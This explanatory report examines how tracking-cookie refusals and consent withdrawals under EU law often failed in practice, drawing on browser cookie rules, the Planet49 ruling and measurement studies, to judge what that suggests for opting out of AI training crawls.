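# What the failure of third-party tracking opt-outs under the GDPR suggests about opting out of AI training crawls

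## What are users and creators trying to refuse, and what does the law let them refuse?

Third-party tracking is the recording of people's browsing across many websites by companies other than the sites they chose to visit. AI training crawls are bulk downloads of web pages by automated programs, which developers use to collect training data for AI models. Many web users want to refuse the tracking, and many writers, artists and publishers want to refuse the crawls. In both cases the refusal is usually a message, such as a click on a cookie banner or a line in a file on a website, and it works only if the company receiving it acts on it.

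The European Union has regulated tracking since 2002, and since 2018 partly through the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, its main law on personal data. This long record offers evidence about whether AI opt-outs will work. However, the EU's rule for tracking cookies is opt-in, not opt-out. Companies must obtain consent first, so a user who does nothing has not legally agreed to be tracked.

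### One visit to a news page

When a reader opens an article on a newspaper's website, the browser requests the page from the newspaper's server. The newspaper is the publisher and also the first party, meaning the website the reader chose to visit. The file the server returns contains the article and instructions to fetch other content, some of it from other companies' servers, such as a video player or a script that fills an advertising slot. The browser contacts each of these companies, usually without any sign to the reader. They are third parties, meaning companies whose code or content loads on someone else's page.

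When the advertising company's server answers, it can send a cookie along with the advertisement. A cookie is a small record that a server stores in a browser and gets back with later requests. Websites use cookies for many ordinary purposes, such as keeping a person logged in. MDN's *Third-party cookies*, a reference page for web developers, defines a first-party cookie as one from the site in the browser's address bar and a third-party cookie as one from anywhere else.

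Say the advertising company's cookie holds only a random number, 48213. The next day the reader visits a shoe shop's website, which loads content from the same advertising company, and the browser sends the number back to that company. The company now has two entries under 48213, an article about knee injuries and a pair of running shoes, and it can add a third at the next site that carries its content. It does not need the reader's name to do this. The newspaper cannot read or delete the advertising company's cookie, because the browser ties each cookie to the domain that set it. A separate browser rule, the same-origin policy, stops the newspaper's code from reading or changing other data that the advertising company's domain has stored in the browser.

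The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Planet49* (2019) describes an example of this technique. In September 2013 Planet49, a German online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery on the web. Entrants typed in their names and addresses, and the company placed cookies on their computers containing a random number that it linked to those details, so the number could be traced to a named person. Its advertising partners' websites carried an iFrame, a window within a page that loads content from elsewhere, for an analytics service named Remintrex. When an entrant visited a partner's site, Remintrex recorded the visit, the product that interested the entrant and whether they bought anything. Planet49 could then send that person advertising emails based on this record. This is a fairly restrained example, since Planet49's notice to entrants promised to keep separate records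 for each partner and not to build profiles across several of them.

A browser cannot easily tell tracking from useful services, because both can use third-party cookies. MDN gives the example of a company whose shop, forum and returns site are on three different domains, and whose customers can sign in once for all three thanks to a third-party cookie. Some browsers restrict these cookies anyway. Firefox by default keeps a separate store of third-party cookies for each site visited, so the number set at the newspaper could not be read at the shoe shop. Safari has similar protections, and Brave blocks tracking cookies. Chrome blocks third-party cookies by default only in Incognito mode.

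### From the same page to a model

The newspaper's article can also end up in an AI model's training data without any reader being involved. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk, first collects the article. One of the most important crawlers is CCBot, run by Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. CCBot identifies itself in its requests and obeys robots.txt, a file in which website owners can ask crawlers not to fetch parts of their site. It also favours pages near the core of the web's link structure, so a newspaper that many sites link to is more likely to be included than an obscure blog.

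If CCBot fetches the article, Common Crawl stores the server's full response in an archive file that nobody later alters, and extracts the plain text into another file. It publishes a new crawl about once a month and says the one for June 2026 contained 2.10 billion web pages.

Raw crawls are full of duplicates, menus and junk, and the Mozilla Foundation found that AI developers choose among filtered versions to train on. Google made one called C4 in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot and trained its T5 models on it. The AI company Hugging Face released another, FineWeb, in 2024. Each is a training dataset, the collection of examples from which a model learns. To train a language model, a developer has it predict text piece by piece, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The article is one of a vast number of texts that affect those numbers, and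 it does not remain in the finished model as a file that someone could find and delete.

Many models have been trained this way. More than 80% of the text units used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, came from filtered Common Crawl data. Common Crawl also cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023, at least 64% of which were trained on filtered versions of its archive. Large developers also run their own crawlers, in which case pages go directly from the website to the company that will train on them.

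The newspaper invited the advertising company onto its page, presumably for money, and the reader is the one with a reason to object to the tracking. The newspaper did not invite the AI crawler, and here the newspaper or the journalist may be the one who objects. They want to control one particular use of the article rather than keep it private, since they have already published it.

### What the law lets a user refuse

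Under an opt-in rule, a company may not go ahead unless a person agrees, and doing nothing does not count as agreeing. Under an opt-out rule, the company may go ahead until the person objects.

The EU's rules on cookies began with an opt-out. Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), known as the ePrivacy Directive, originally let companies store information on a user's device if they gave the user clear information and offered "the right to refuse". In 2009 the EU replaced the right to refuse with a requirement of consent. Since then, member states have had to ensure that nobody stores information on a user's device, or reads information already there, unless the user has agreed after receiving a clear explanation. The article exempts storage or access for the sole purpose of transmitting a communication, and storage or access that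 is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The second exemption plausibly covers a cookie that keeps track of a shopping basket, but not one that tracks a user from a newspaper's website to a shoe shop's.

The ePrivacy Directive uses the definition of consent in general data protection law, which since 2018 has been the GDPR. Under Article 4(11), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

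The Planet49 case tested how much a user must do to consent. The company's lottery form had two checkboxes. The first, which let sponsors contact the entrant, started empty, and nobody could enter without ticking it. The second, which allowed tracking cookies, was already ticked, so entrants who did not want them had to untick it. A federation of German consumer organisations sued. A regional appeal court sided with the company on the cookie box, reasoning that users would realise they could untick it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required.

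The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pre-ticked box is not consent under either the older data protection law or the GDPR. It reasoned that nobody can establish whether a user who leaves the tick in place has agreed, because the user may not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. The Court also concluded from the 2009 change of wording that companies could no longer presume consent. Planet49, the lottery's organiser, could not rely on entrants' clicks on the button to take part, because consent has to relate specifically to the cookies. The judgment applies whether or not the stored information counts as personal data, and it obliges companies to tell users how long the cookies will operate and whether third parties can access them. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019),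 the interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

Planet49 required people to agree to advertising, by ticking the first box, before they could enter the lottery. The Court did not decide whether consent on such terms is freely given, because the German judges had not raised the question.

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, users can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. A site does not meet that standard if users can accept with one click on a banner but must search through several menus to withdraw. Anything a company lawfully did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. Article 7 also requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to be able to prove that the person consented.

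The GDPR contains an opt-out in Article 21, the right to object. It applies to some processing that companies may carry out without consent, for example when they can show a legitimate interest in it. A person who objects must normally give grounds that relate to his or her own situation, and the company may continue if it demonstrates compelling reasons that override the person's interests. An objection to direct marketing needs no grounds, and the company must stop using the data for that purpose. People may also object "by automated means using technical specifications", which in principle allows a browser to do it for them. The right to object does not replace the consent requirement for the cookie itself. A company that claims a legitimate interest in analysing what it has learned about a reader still needed the reader's consent to store and read the cookie's identifying number.

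The consent rule of 2009 is still the law in December 2026, but it may change. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under that text, websites would still need consent for most cookies, but not for six listed purposes, which include measuring advertisements matched only to the page on screen (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and negotiations on a final text cannot start before it does.

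### What failed, then?

Because the law required opt-in consent, "the failure of the opt-out" means only that refusals and withdrawals often did not work in practice. Legally, a reader who said nothing had not consented. But in a browser that does not block third-party cookies, the advertising company's code runs and sets its cookie unless someone prevents it, and those able to prevent it were mostly the publisher and the advertising company. The opt-in rule could therefore work like an opt-out, with tracking on by default.

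The tracking rule that companies failed to carry out was an opt-in rule, so its history cannot show that opt-in rules for AI training would succeed where opt-out rules fail. It is better evidence of what happens to a refusal, under either kind of rule, when the companies that must carry it out stand to lose by it.

EU copyright law sets the opposite default for commercial AI training. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that under a 2019 directive, developers may generally copy material from the web for training unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right in machine-readable form. Developers are therefore free to copy the work of a photographer who has never heard of AI training and so hasn't reserved the right, whereas a lottery entrant who overlooked a ticked box had not given consent.

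Creators thus start from a weaker legal position than web users did, but that alone does not determine how well their refusals will work. Tracking opt-outs may have failed partly because of the way browsers load pages, with many companies present on a single visit, and a crawler that deals directly with one website may avoid those problems. Other causes may arise wherever a company profits from ignoring a refusal and the person who refused cannot see what it did. Each proposed cause can be checked against how crawlers work and how their operators behave, to see whether it is also present in crawling.

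## Why could a website not carry out a visitor's refusal by itself?

A website could not carry out a visitor's refusal by itself partly because the browser ties each cookie to a domain and enforces the same-origin policy. These two rules set different boundaries, although privacy writers often attribute the difficulty to the same-origin policy alone.

### Two browser rules

A browser runs code from many authors at once, and some of them may be malicious. If a reader has a bank's website open in one tab and a newspaper's in another, the same-origin policy stops code on the newspaper's page from reading the bank balance. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of a web address's scheme (such as http or its encrypted form, https), host (the server's name) and port (a number that identifies one service on that server). Two addresses share an origin only if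 all three match. A website's main page and login page therefore have different origins if they are on different subdomains, as the examples in web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* show.

When a script tries to use something that belongs to another page, the browser compares that page's origin with the origin of the page running the script. It gives the script access if the two match and normally refuses if they differ. W3C's *Semantics, structure, and APIs of HTML documents* (2012), a draft of the HTML standard, requires browsers to raise a security error when a script tries to access the properties of a document from another origin.

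The policy restricts reading much more than loading or sending. A page may run scripts from other origins, display their images or whole documents, and send information to them. The newspaper can therefore load an advertising company's code.

What that code can do depends on how the newspaper loads it. According to Barth, the browser runs an imported script with the privileges of the page that imported it, so an advertising script placed directly in the newspaper's page can read the article and many of the newspaper's own cookies. If the newspaper puts the advertisement in a frame instead, the document in the frame keeps the advertising company's origin, and the policy separates it from the newspaper's page. In both cases, the newspaper's code cannot read what the browser has stored for the advertising company's domain.

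Cookies are older than the modern idea of an origin, as Barth points out, and they follow a separate rule. The rule is set out in the current specification, *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), which the internet's standards body approved in December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025). The browser stores each cookie under a domain and returns it only to servers whose names match that domain. The browser ignores any cookie that a server tries to set for a domain that does not cover the server's own name.

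Deletion works the same way. A server removes a cookie by sending a replacement with the same name, domain and path, and an expiry date in the past. The newspaper can't remove the advertising company's cookie like this, because the browser would discard a replacement for someone else's domain. Code on the newspaper's page can't remove it either, because W3C specifies that a script can get only the cookies that apply to its own document.

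The two rules give different results in ordinary cases. Two services on different ports of one server have different origins but share cookies. Two subdomains of the newspaper also have different origins, but either can set a cookie that both receive. An advertising script that runs directly in the newspaper's page can save its identifying number in a cookie on the newspaper's domain, and the newspaper can delete that cookie even though another company's code created it. Munir, Siby and colleagues (2023) studied first-party tracking cookies of this sort in *CookieGraph*.

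The cookie domain rule directly stops the newspaper from deleting the advertising company's third-party cookie. The same-origin policy stops it from doing so indirectly. A document in the advertising company's frame may have access to that company's cookies, and without the policy the newspaper's script could use that document to delete them.

### A reader accepts, then withdraws

Suppose that on Monday the reader opens the newspaper's article about knee injuries in a browser that allows third-party cookies, and clicks "accept". The newspaper's consent platform is software that shows the banner, records the choice and passes it to other companies. It saves the answer in a cookie on the newspaper's domain and loads the advertising company's code. The advertising company sets its cookie, again with the number 48213, and opens a record. On Thursday the reader reopens the banner and withdraws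 consent.

The newspaper can carry out part of this withdrawal immediately. Its consent platform replaces the saved "yes" with a "no", and the next page loads without the advertising company's code, which had made the browser contact the company. The company then learns nothing more about what the reader does on the site, unless the newspaper passes on data by some other route.

But the number 48213 is still in the browser. The shoe shop also loads the advertising company's code, so the company can add a visit there to Monday's record. Bingler and colleagues recommend that browsers keep a cookie for at most 400 days, but the company can restart that period by setting the cookie again whenever the browser contacts it.

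The advertising company could end this by deleting the cookie and erasing the record on its servers, but it first has to learn of the withdrawal. How cookies work makes this difficult. A server can delete a cookie only when it answers a request from the browser that holds it, and if the newspaper stops loading the company's code, its pages produce no more such requests. The newspaper normally cannot write to the company and ask it to erase the record for 48213 either, because it does not know that number unless the two have matched their identifiers.

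A thorough withdrawal would therefore involve one last request from the reader's browser to the advertising company, containing the number and notice of the withdrawal. The newspaper could trigger that request, but it could not make the company act on it or inspect the company's cookie or servers afterwards to see whether it had.

Readers can delete the cookie themselves in the browser's settings, because the browser, unlike the newspaper, can reach cookies from every domain. The tracking company keeps its existing record on its servers but can no longer use the number in the deleted cookie to recognise the browser. To delete only this cookie, a reader would need to know which company had set it. Deleting every cookie is easier, but it also erases the one in which the newspaper recorded the refusal, so the banner comes back.

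The cookie domain rule also explains why readers face so many banners. The newspaper stores the refusal under its own domain, so the shoe shop cannot read it and has to ask again. But in a browser that allows third-party cookies, a tracker can use the same identifying number to recognise the reader across sites.

### Opt-out cookies

The advertising industry developed two ways for visitors to tell many companies their choice at once. One is a central web page where companies set opt-out cookies. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a consortium of American advertising groups, has offered such a page, called AdChoices, since 2010.

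Because the opt-out page, like the newspaper, cannot set cookies for other companies, it has the reader's browser contact each participating company. Each company's server then sets a cookie on its own domain to record the opt-out. The browser sends that cookie with later requests to the company, which is then supposed to stop choosing advertisements based on the reader's past browsing.

In The Markup's *I Tried to Use the Ad Tech Industry's Tool to Opt Out* (2021), a reporter tried to opt out of tracking by the tool's 129 participating companies. In Firefox, with its normal settings, 38 companies registered the opt-out. Firefox was blocking third-party cookies, including the ones meant to record the refusal. In Chrome, which allowed them, 108 companies registered it at the first attempt. About half a dozen more attempts raised the number to 125, where it stayed. The reporter then turned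 off Firefox's cookie blocking and, after several more attempts, reduced the failures there to three, but this also lowered the browser's protection against every other tracking company.

The remaining companies gave varied explanations. Marchex had an integration fault it had not known about, which it fixed within days. LKQD Technologies sent a video of the opt-out working, but it still failed for the reporter. KBMG pointed to a data-deletion form that required a scan of a driving licence. Six or so of the reporter's colleagues also tried the page, and none managed to opt out of every company on the first try. One newsroom's test does not measure the public's experience, but some opt-outs failed even though the companies had volunteered to take part.

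Even after a successful opt-out, companies could go on collecting data as long as they did not use it to personalise advertisements. Lou Mastria, the alliance's executive director, told The Markup that most participants did stop collecting data for that purpose, because separating it from other data was more trouble. He also pointed to more than 120 enforcement cases brought under the programme. But companies outside the programme had promised nothing, and clearing the browser's cookies also deleted the opt-outs. The alliance's Canadian counterpart, DAAC, warns Safari users that their opt-outs last only a limited time unless they keep returning to the tool.

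Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, an association of online publishers, objected to the reliance on cookies. He told The Markup that nobody who wanted opting out to be easy would design it that way. MediaPost's *DAA Revamps Behavioral Targeting Opt-Out Mechanism* reported that the Digital Advertising Alliance planned to offer a browser extension as an alternative, which can store a visitor's choice without using cookies.

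Visitors also have few ways to check what an opt-out does. Bui, Tang and Shin (2022), in *Do Opt-Outs Really Opt Me Out?*, built software to check whether trackers kept the opt-out promises in their privacy policies, because nothing guaranteed that they would.

### The consent string

In Europe, the industry's main answer was to send companies a record of the reader's choices. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, launched its Transparency and Consent Framework in 2018. In this framework, a website's consent platform turns the reader's choices into a consent string, a line of characters that works like a long list of yes and no boxes. Some boxes stand for purposes, such as choosing personalised advertisements, and others stand for companies, each numbered on a list that IAB Europe maintains. The string does not cover individual cookies, and the framework does not support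 listing them by name, according to iubenda, a company that sells cookie-compliance software.

Code on the newspaper's page can get the string from the consent platform. The requests that go out when the newspaper auctions an advertising slot also include the string. Each company that receives it is supposed to look up its own number and its intended purposes, and to go ahead only if the string permits it. If the reader withdraws consent, the consent platform writes a new string with the relevant boxes changed to "no".

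This is more practical than opt-out cookies because the newspaper can keep the string under its own domain, so recording a refusal does not depend on 129 companies each managing to set a cookie. But the new string has no effect on the number 48213. The advertising company learns from the string that the reader has withdrawn, and it must still delete its cookie or stop using it. IAB Europe's rules oblige participants to respect the string, but browsers do not enforce those rules.

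The framework also once had a way to spare readers repeated banners. Under its original "global" option, consent platforms saved the string in a shared cookie on a domain that IAB Europe controlled. Platforms on other participating websites could read it there, so a reader who had answered at the newspaper might not have to answer again at the shoe shop. But this was a third-party cookie, so it became unreliable once browsers began to block them. IAB Europe withdrew the option in 2021, and each website now keeps its own string. Websites could use the shared cookie to learn what a reader had chosen elsewhere, but it gave them no more power over the companies that received the choice.

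### What regulators expected of publishers

The Italian Data Protection Authority accepted that publishers had limited control over third-party cookies. In its *Simplified Arrangements to Provide Information and Obtain Consent Regarding Cookies* (2014), it wrote that "it would appear impossible to require a publisher" to inform visitors about third parties' cookies and obtain consent for them.

The regulator's reasons concerned publishers' dealings with the companies that set cookies through their websites, not browser security. Publishers often dealt with these companies only through intermediaries. They did not know how the companies used the data, and the companies could change their cookies at any time. Many publishers were also individuals or small businesses, and the regulator considered them the weaker party next to large advertising companies.

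The regulator therefore treated publishers as a kind of technical intermediary for third-party cookies. A publisher still had to show a banner disclosing those cookies and provide a page with links to the third parties' own notices and consent forms. If it had no direct dealings with the third parties, it could link to the websites of the intermediaries between them instead. A visitor who wanted to refuse a particular company's cookies could follow the link and do so there.

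The text covers information and consent but does not explicitly state who must provide an opt-out. iubenda acknowledges this, and infers that the third party must provide it because the publisher lacks control. The inference is reasonable, but it also suits iubenda, whose own cookie policies rely on such links. Other regulators put more responsibility on websites. According to iubenda, Spain's regulator expected publishers and third parties to cooperate in informing users, and held both responsible.

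Parts of the Italian approach did not last. The 2014 text let websites treat continued browsing as consent, which is hard to reconcile with the Planet49 judgment's requirement of active agreement. In another 2019 case, Fashion ID, the EU's Court of Justice held that a website embedding Facebook's "Like" button shared legal responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The website also had to obtain any consent needed for the collection and sending. This division of legal responsibility is similar to the division of technical control, since a website decides whether to load another company's code but does not control what data that company keeps.

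### Does browser security make opt-outs impossible?

The privacy consultant Alexander Hanff argued in 2026 that it does. Hanff's That Privacy Guy post, *The Opt-Out Illusion*, targets American state privacy laws, most of which let companies track people until they object. It also promotes WebSentinel Guard, Hanff's own product, which competes with existing consent tools.

Hanff first argues that an opt-out comes too late. Where the law allows tracking by default, websites usually load trackers as soon as the page opens. By the time a visitor finds the opt-out link, other companies have received data about the visit and stored their identifiers. The consent tool also runs on the publisher's page, so the same-origin policy prevents it from seeing, changing or deleting cookies that belong to other domains. At most it can stop loading the trackers on later pages, and Hanff concludes that the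 opt-out cannot enforce a refusal by itself.

That Privacy Guy published an audit of 98 news, media and reference websites, drawn from the 200 largest in English. Hanff's software opened each one in a standard installation of Chrome and left it for five minutes without clicking anything. The median website ran 285 scripts and connected the browser to 10 third-party hosts, and the highest number of hosts was 107. Ninety-two of the websites set cookies, and 640 of the 2,015 different cookies belonged to third parties.

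These figures are good evidence that large websites load a lot of outside code before a visitor makes any choice. They don't show what happens after an opt-out, because nobody opted out. Hanff also does not report which country the browser connected from, and many websites work differently for European and American visitors. About two thirds of the cookies were first-party, so the websites could have deleted them themselves, including any set by trackers' code.

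The audit also recorded 50,790 attempts at fingerprinting, which means recognising a browser by traits such as its screen size instead of a stored number. Hanff is right that an opt-out has nothing to delete in such cases. But fingerprinting and data that a company already holds on its servers are both separate problems from the same-origin policy. As support, Hanff's post also credits The Markup with finding that an advertising server had overwritten an opt-out cookie with a new tracking number, but The Markup's article contains no such finding.

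Hanff is right that a publisher's consent tool cannot delete another company's cookie, although the cookie domain rule is the more direct reason. A withdrawal can still work fully if the advertising company cooperates, because it can delete its own cookie whenever the browser contacts it. Hanff also says that WebSentinel Guard removes third-party cookies when a visitor revokes consent. The post does not explain how, but if the claim is true, publishers can do more than the rest of his argument implies.

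A more important limit on the argument is that a website can avoid the problem by holding back the advertising company's code until the reader answers the banner. If the reader refuses, the browser never contacts the company from that page, so the company can't set a cookie, take a fingerprint or record the visit. The newspaper can do this alone, without access to anyone else's cookies. Hanff accepts this point when praising the European rule, noting that scripts that never load write no cookies.

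EU law already required websites to wait for consent before setting tracking cookies. American websites could also wait, since browsers work the same way in the US, but they have little reason to when the law permits tracking by default. Hanff's evidence is therefore a stronger objection to loading trackers by default than to opt-outs themselves.

Waiting for an answer before loading trackers does little for a reader who agrees and later withdraws consent, because the advertising company has already set its cookie and started its record. But the company can use that cookie only when a website loads its code. If the shoe shop also waited for an answer and the reader refused there, the number 48213 would sit unused in the browser. The browser's rules therefore explain why withdrawing consent is hard, but not why a refusal at the first banner should fail. When a tracker loaded despite such a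 refusal, the cause was the website's own code or configuration, or a decision not to wait.

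## What happened when people refused or withdrew consent?

On most websites, refusing consent at the first banner prevented much of the tracking that accepting would have started, although some tracking usually continued. Withdrawing consent later worked less well. Many websites left tracking cookies in the browser, and many did not report the withdrawal to companies that had been told of the consent.

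### Withdrawing consent

The most detailed evidence on withdrawal comes from Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues (2025), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*. Between March and June 2024, they tried to visit the 200 highest-ranked web domains from inside the EU and reached a working page on 158. They recorded the browser's cookies on arrival, after accepting everything, after withdrawing that consent, and after refusing at the outset in a freshly cleaned browser. A researcher looked for each site's withdrawal option by hand because the sites differed too much for software to find it reliably.

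Of the 120 sites where visitors could withdraw consent through the website itself, 69 (57.5%) left advertising or analytics cookies in the browser afterwards. On most sites, visitors who accepted and later withdrew had as many of these cookies as when they had accepted, and more than if they had refused at the first banner.

The researchers used a program called CookieBlock to decide which cookies served advertising or analytics, and it makes some mistakes. They counted all such cookies in the browser, so the 57.5% includes both cookies on the website's own domain, which the website could have deleted, and third-party cookies, which it could not. A leftover cookie allows a company to keep using it but does not prove that the company did.

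The option to withdraw consent could be hard to find. Eight of the 158 sites kept an icon for it on the page, and 74 required one step, usually a link in the footer. Another 35 put the option inside a privacy or cookie policy. Thirty-two sent visitors elsewhere. For example, Wikipedia and Discord pointed to browser settings or other companies' opt-out links, the World Health Organization asked people to get in touch, and Tumblr required them to log in. Nine sites offered no option, but only four had set advertising or analytics cookies. The researchers judged that sites requiring two or more steps broke the GDPR's rule that withdrawing must be as easy as consenting, since a consent banner appears without any searching.

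Of the 56 websites with a recognised consent platform, 43 offered withdrawal in one step or none, compared with 32 of the 105 others. The total is 161 sites rather than 158 because some of the published figures are still based on an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024), which counted 161 reachable sites.

### Did other companies learn of the withdrawal?

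To study how websites handled consent choices, Kancherla and colleagues needed sites whose consent records they could read. They found 281, with 56 from the top 200 sites and 225 from a random sample of 1,000 lower-ranked ones. All of them used IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework or OneTrust, a popular consent platform that stores choices in its own way.

Only 163 of the 281 sites used IAB Europe's framework, although the paper's abstract describes all of them as users. Visitors could withdraw consent on 136 of the 163. The main finding is that on 101 of these 136 sites (74%), the browser sent at least one third party a consent string after the visitor accepted, but sent that company no updated string after the visitor withdrew. On 45 sites, none of the companies that had received the original string received the new one. The companies that most often did not receive it included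 Criteo and Google's DoubleClick, both large advertising businesses.

On 68 of the 101 sites, companies that had not been told about a withdrawal of consent set cookies after it, so the browser must still have been contacting them. Some of the failures to tell companies do have an innocent explanation, because a website that stops loading a company's code after a withdrawal also stops sending it messages.

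Some companies may also have learned of the withdrawal in ways the researchers could not see. Servers can notify each other without going through the browser, and a company's code can request the current consent string from the consent platform. The researchers checked requests to the consent platforms and found only 23 of 238 sites where a company had fetched the visitor's consent but not the later withdrawal. The 74% is therefore good evidence that websites often failed to send the update with their requests, but it may overstate how often companies remained unaware of the withdrawal.

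Some websites did not record the withdrawal correctly even in their own records. On 22 of the 136 sites, the consent string still contained a "yes" in at least one place after withdrawal. For instance, the *Detroit Free Press* site's consent platform returned the correct status to code that queried it, but a cookie still held the old one. OneTrust's records had a similar fault on 22 of 152 sites.

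These errors could also mislead regulators. A company that receives the consent but not the withdrawal still has what looks like proof that it may process the data. The researchers wrote to 23 companies about the problems. Three acknowledged the message and expressed interest in improving, six sent automated replies and 14 had not answered after a reminder.

### Refusing at the first banner

Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, tested refusals on a larger group of websites. In May 2026 their software, connecting from the UK, where cookie law still resembles the EU's, reached 2,061 sites and found a cookie notice on 1,058. It made no choice on one visit to each site, accepted cookies on another and refused them on a third. It cleared the browser between visits and counted requests to known trackers.

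Sites with a notice averaged 43.4 tracker requests before any choice, 218.5 after acceptance and 44.5 after refusal. Refusing avoided the fivefold increase that followed acceptance, but it did not undo the tracking that had started before the visitor could answer. Tracker requests rose after refusal on 62% of the 602 sites where the study succeeded in refusing consent using software. The rise was probably small in most cases, since the median was 16 requests before a choice and 18 after a refusal. Some of the requests before a choice may have been lawful, because the UK relaxed its consent rule for certain low-risk cookies in February 2026.

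Researchers who counted cookies instead of requests reached very different figures. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite Bouhoula and colleagues, who studied 97,000 EU websites and found advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal on 65.4% of those with a reject option. They also cite Bollinger and colleagues, who found that 21.3% of sites created cookies despite a refusal. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, crawled EU websites in 2025 and found cookies after a refusal on 23% of the 838 that showed a banner, and cookies before any choice on 44%. However, their test counted all cookies, including those that need no consent.

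In all of these studies, at least a substantial minority of websites did not fully carry out a refusal. The numbers should not be read as a trend, because the teams chose different websites and defined failure differently, and some counted tracker requests while others counted stored cookies.

Similar problems exist where the law allows tracking until someone objects. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025 and tried several ways of opting out. In their data, 82.7% of advertisers never received either of the two American consent strings, and opting out by any method only slightly reduced the loading of advertising content. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found a much larger effect in the UK, although the two teams measured different things.

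### When consent on one website affects another

Most of these tests began with a browser that had no stored cookies, but real visitors carry cookies from one website to the next. The reader who accepted tracking at the newspaper may arrive at the shoe shop with the number 48213 already stored in a cookie. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (Rasaii, Dao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often browsers send such cookies to trackers before the visitor answers the second website's banner.

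In July 2024, researchers used software to accept the cookie banners on about 3,000 websites, keep the cookies, and then visit thousands of other sites that offered a reject option. On roughly half of those other sites, the browser sent a tracker at least one of the saved cookies before the software had made a choice. Refusing had no immediate effect on those cookies, and the websites deleted very few of them. After the software refused and reloaded the page, the browser stopped sending about a quarter of them on average.

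Few people accept 3,000 banners in two weeks, and the researchers had turned off Firefox's protection against cross-site cookies, so the share is probably lower in ordinary browsing. But in one analysis of 5,915 sites where the software had accepted, the 90 that required visitors to accept tracking or pay accounted for more than 35% of the cookies in question. Someone who refuses wherever possible may therefore still pick up many tracking cookies from a few newspapers that charge for refusal.

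Despite the good record of consent platforms, websites that used them in this study sent 6.9 times as many of these cookies as websites with their own banners. The researchers suggest that sites with complicated advertising arrangements may be more likely to use a consent platform, so the platforms themselves may not be the cause.

### How banners shaped and recorded the choice

Many visitors never refused consent, because the banner steered them towards accepting. Utz and colleagues showed in 2019 that a banner's position affects how people respond to it. According to Rasaii and colleagues, a 2020 study by Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the banner's first screen raised consent by about 23%. Nouwens and colleagues also found that a single click on the five largest consent platforms gave consent to a median of 315 companies.

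Other banners recorded an answer that the visitor had not given. In 2020, Matte and colleagues reported cases on websites using IAB Europe's framework in which companies received a positive consent string that did not match the visitor's recorded choice. In their review of European research, Aziz and Wilson report that consent platforms sometimes registered a "yes" before visitors had answered, and that advertisers on over 70% of the websites in two studies claimed a legitimate interest as a reason to ignore refusals.

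Some of these faults have become less common. IAB Europe closed the legitimate-interest loophole in a later version of its framework, after regulators investigated it. In 2024 Kancherla and colleagues found a false "yes" on arrival at only one of 163 websites using the framework, and after a refusal at only three of 150. In 2025 Singh and colleagues found no banners with only an accept button, and they attribute the change to large fines. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found 29 such banners in May 2026, but these were less than 3% of the notices they examined. They also found that about a third of the notices offering a choice still made the accept option more prominent.

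### Trackers that ignored their own opt-outs

A tracking company that offers an opt-out on its own website controls both the button and the cookie, so it does not rely on a publisher to pass on the refusal. *Do Opt-Outs Really Opt Me Out?* used software to search 2,981 trackers for such buttons and found 165 with an English-language opt-out that the software could operate.

It caught 11 of these 165 trackers (7%) breaking their own privacy policies. Most of the 165 had not clearly promised to stop tracking, and some promised only to stop showing personalised advertisements. The software identified a promise to stop tracking or collecting data at 42 of the companies, so the 11 are about a quarter of those it could have caught breaking one. When the researchers checked 61 trackers by hand, they found 16 that broke such a promise, also about a quarter.

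Criteo, one of the trackers the software caught, said in its policy that opting out would delete the cookies that let it recognise a browser. Clicking the button created a cookie recording the opt-out but left the cookie with the browser's unique number in place. The researchers found that all the other trackers the software caught also stored the refusal correctly but kept their tracking cookies. They suspected unfinished or faulty code, but noted that trackers also have a financial reason to make opting out difficult.

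### Did the GDPR reduce tracking?

Rasaii and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the GDPR reduced third-party tracking per website in the EU and made privacy policies easier to see, though violations continued. They do not say how large the reduction in tracking was or how long it lasted, and part of any reduction could have come from browsers that began blocking third-party cookies in the same years.

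Comparing visits to the same website avoids that difficulty. On 590 sites, Clarke and Mehrnezhad could compare a visit that ended in acceptance with one that ended in refusal. Refusing led to fewer tracker requests on 451 of them, the same number on 101 and more on 38. The average number of cookies was 50.6 after acceptance and 12.8 after refusal. If the browser holds no cookies from earlier acceptances, refusing therefore reduces tracker requests on about three quarters of websites.

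This does not show how much the law reduced tracking. It also leaves out the 1,003 sites that showed no notice, which averaged 35.9 tracker requests. UK law may not apply to some of those sites, but others probably needed consent and did not ask for it.

### Who had to pass on a withdrawal?

Under the GDPR, a company that relies on a person's consent to process data must stop once the person withdraws that consent, and must erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. When the newspaper and the advertising company are both involved, the law has to divide these duties between them.

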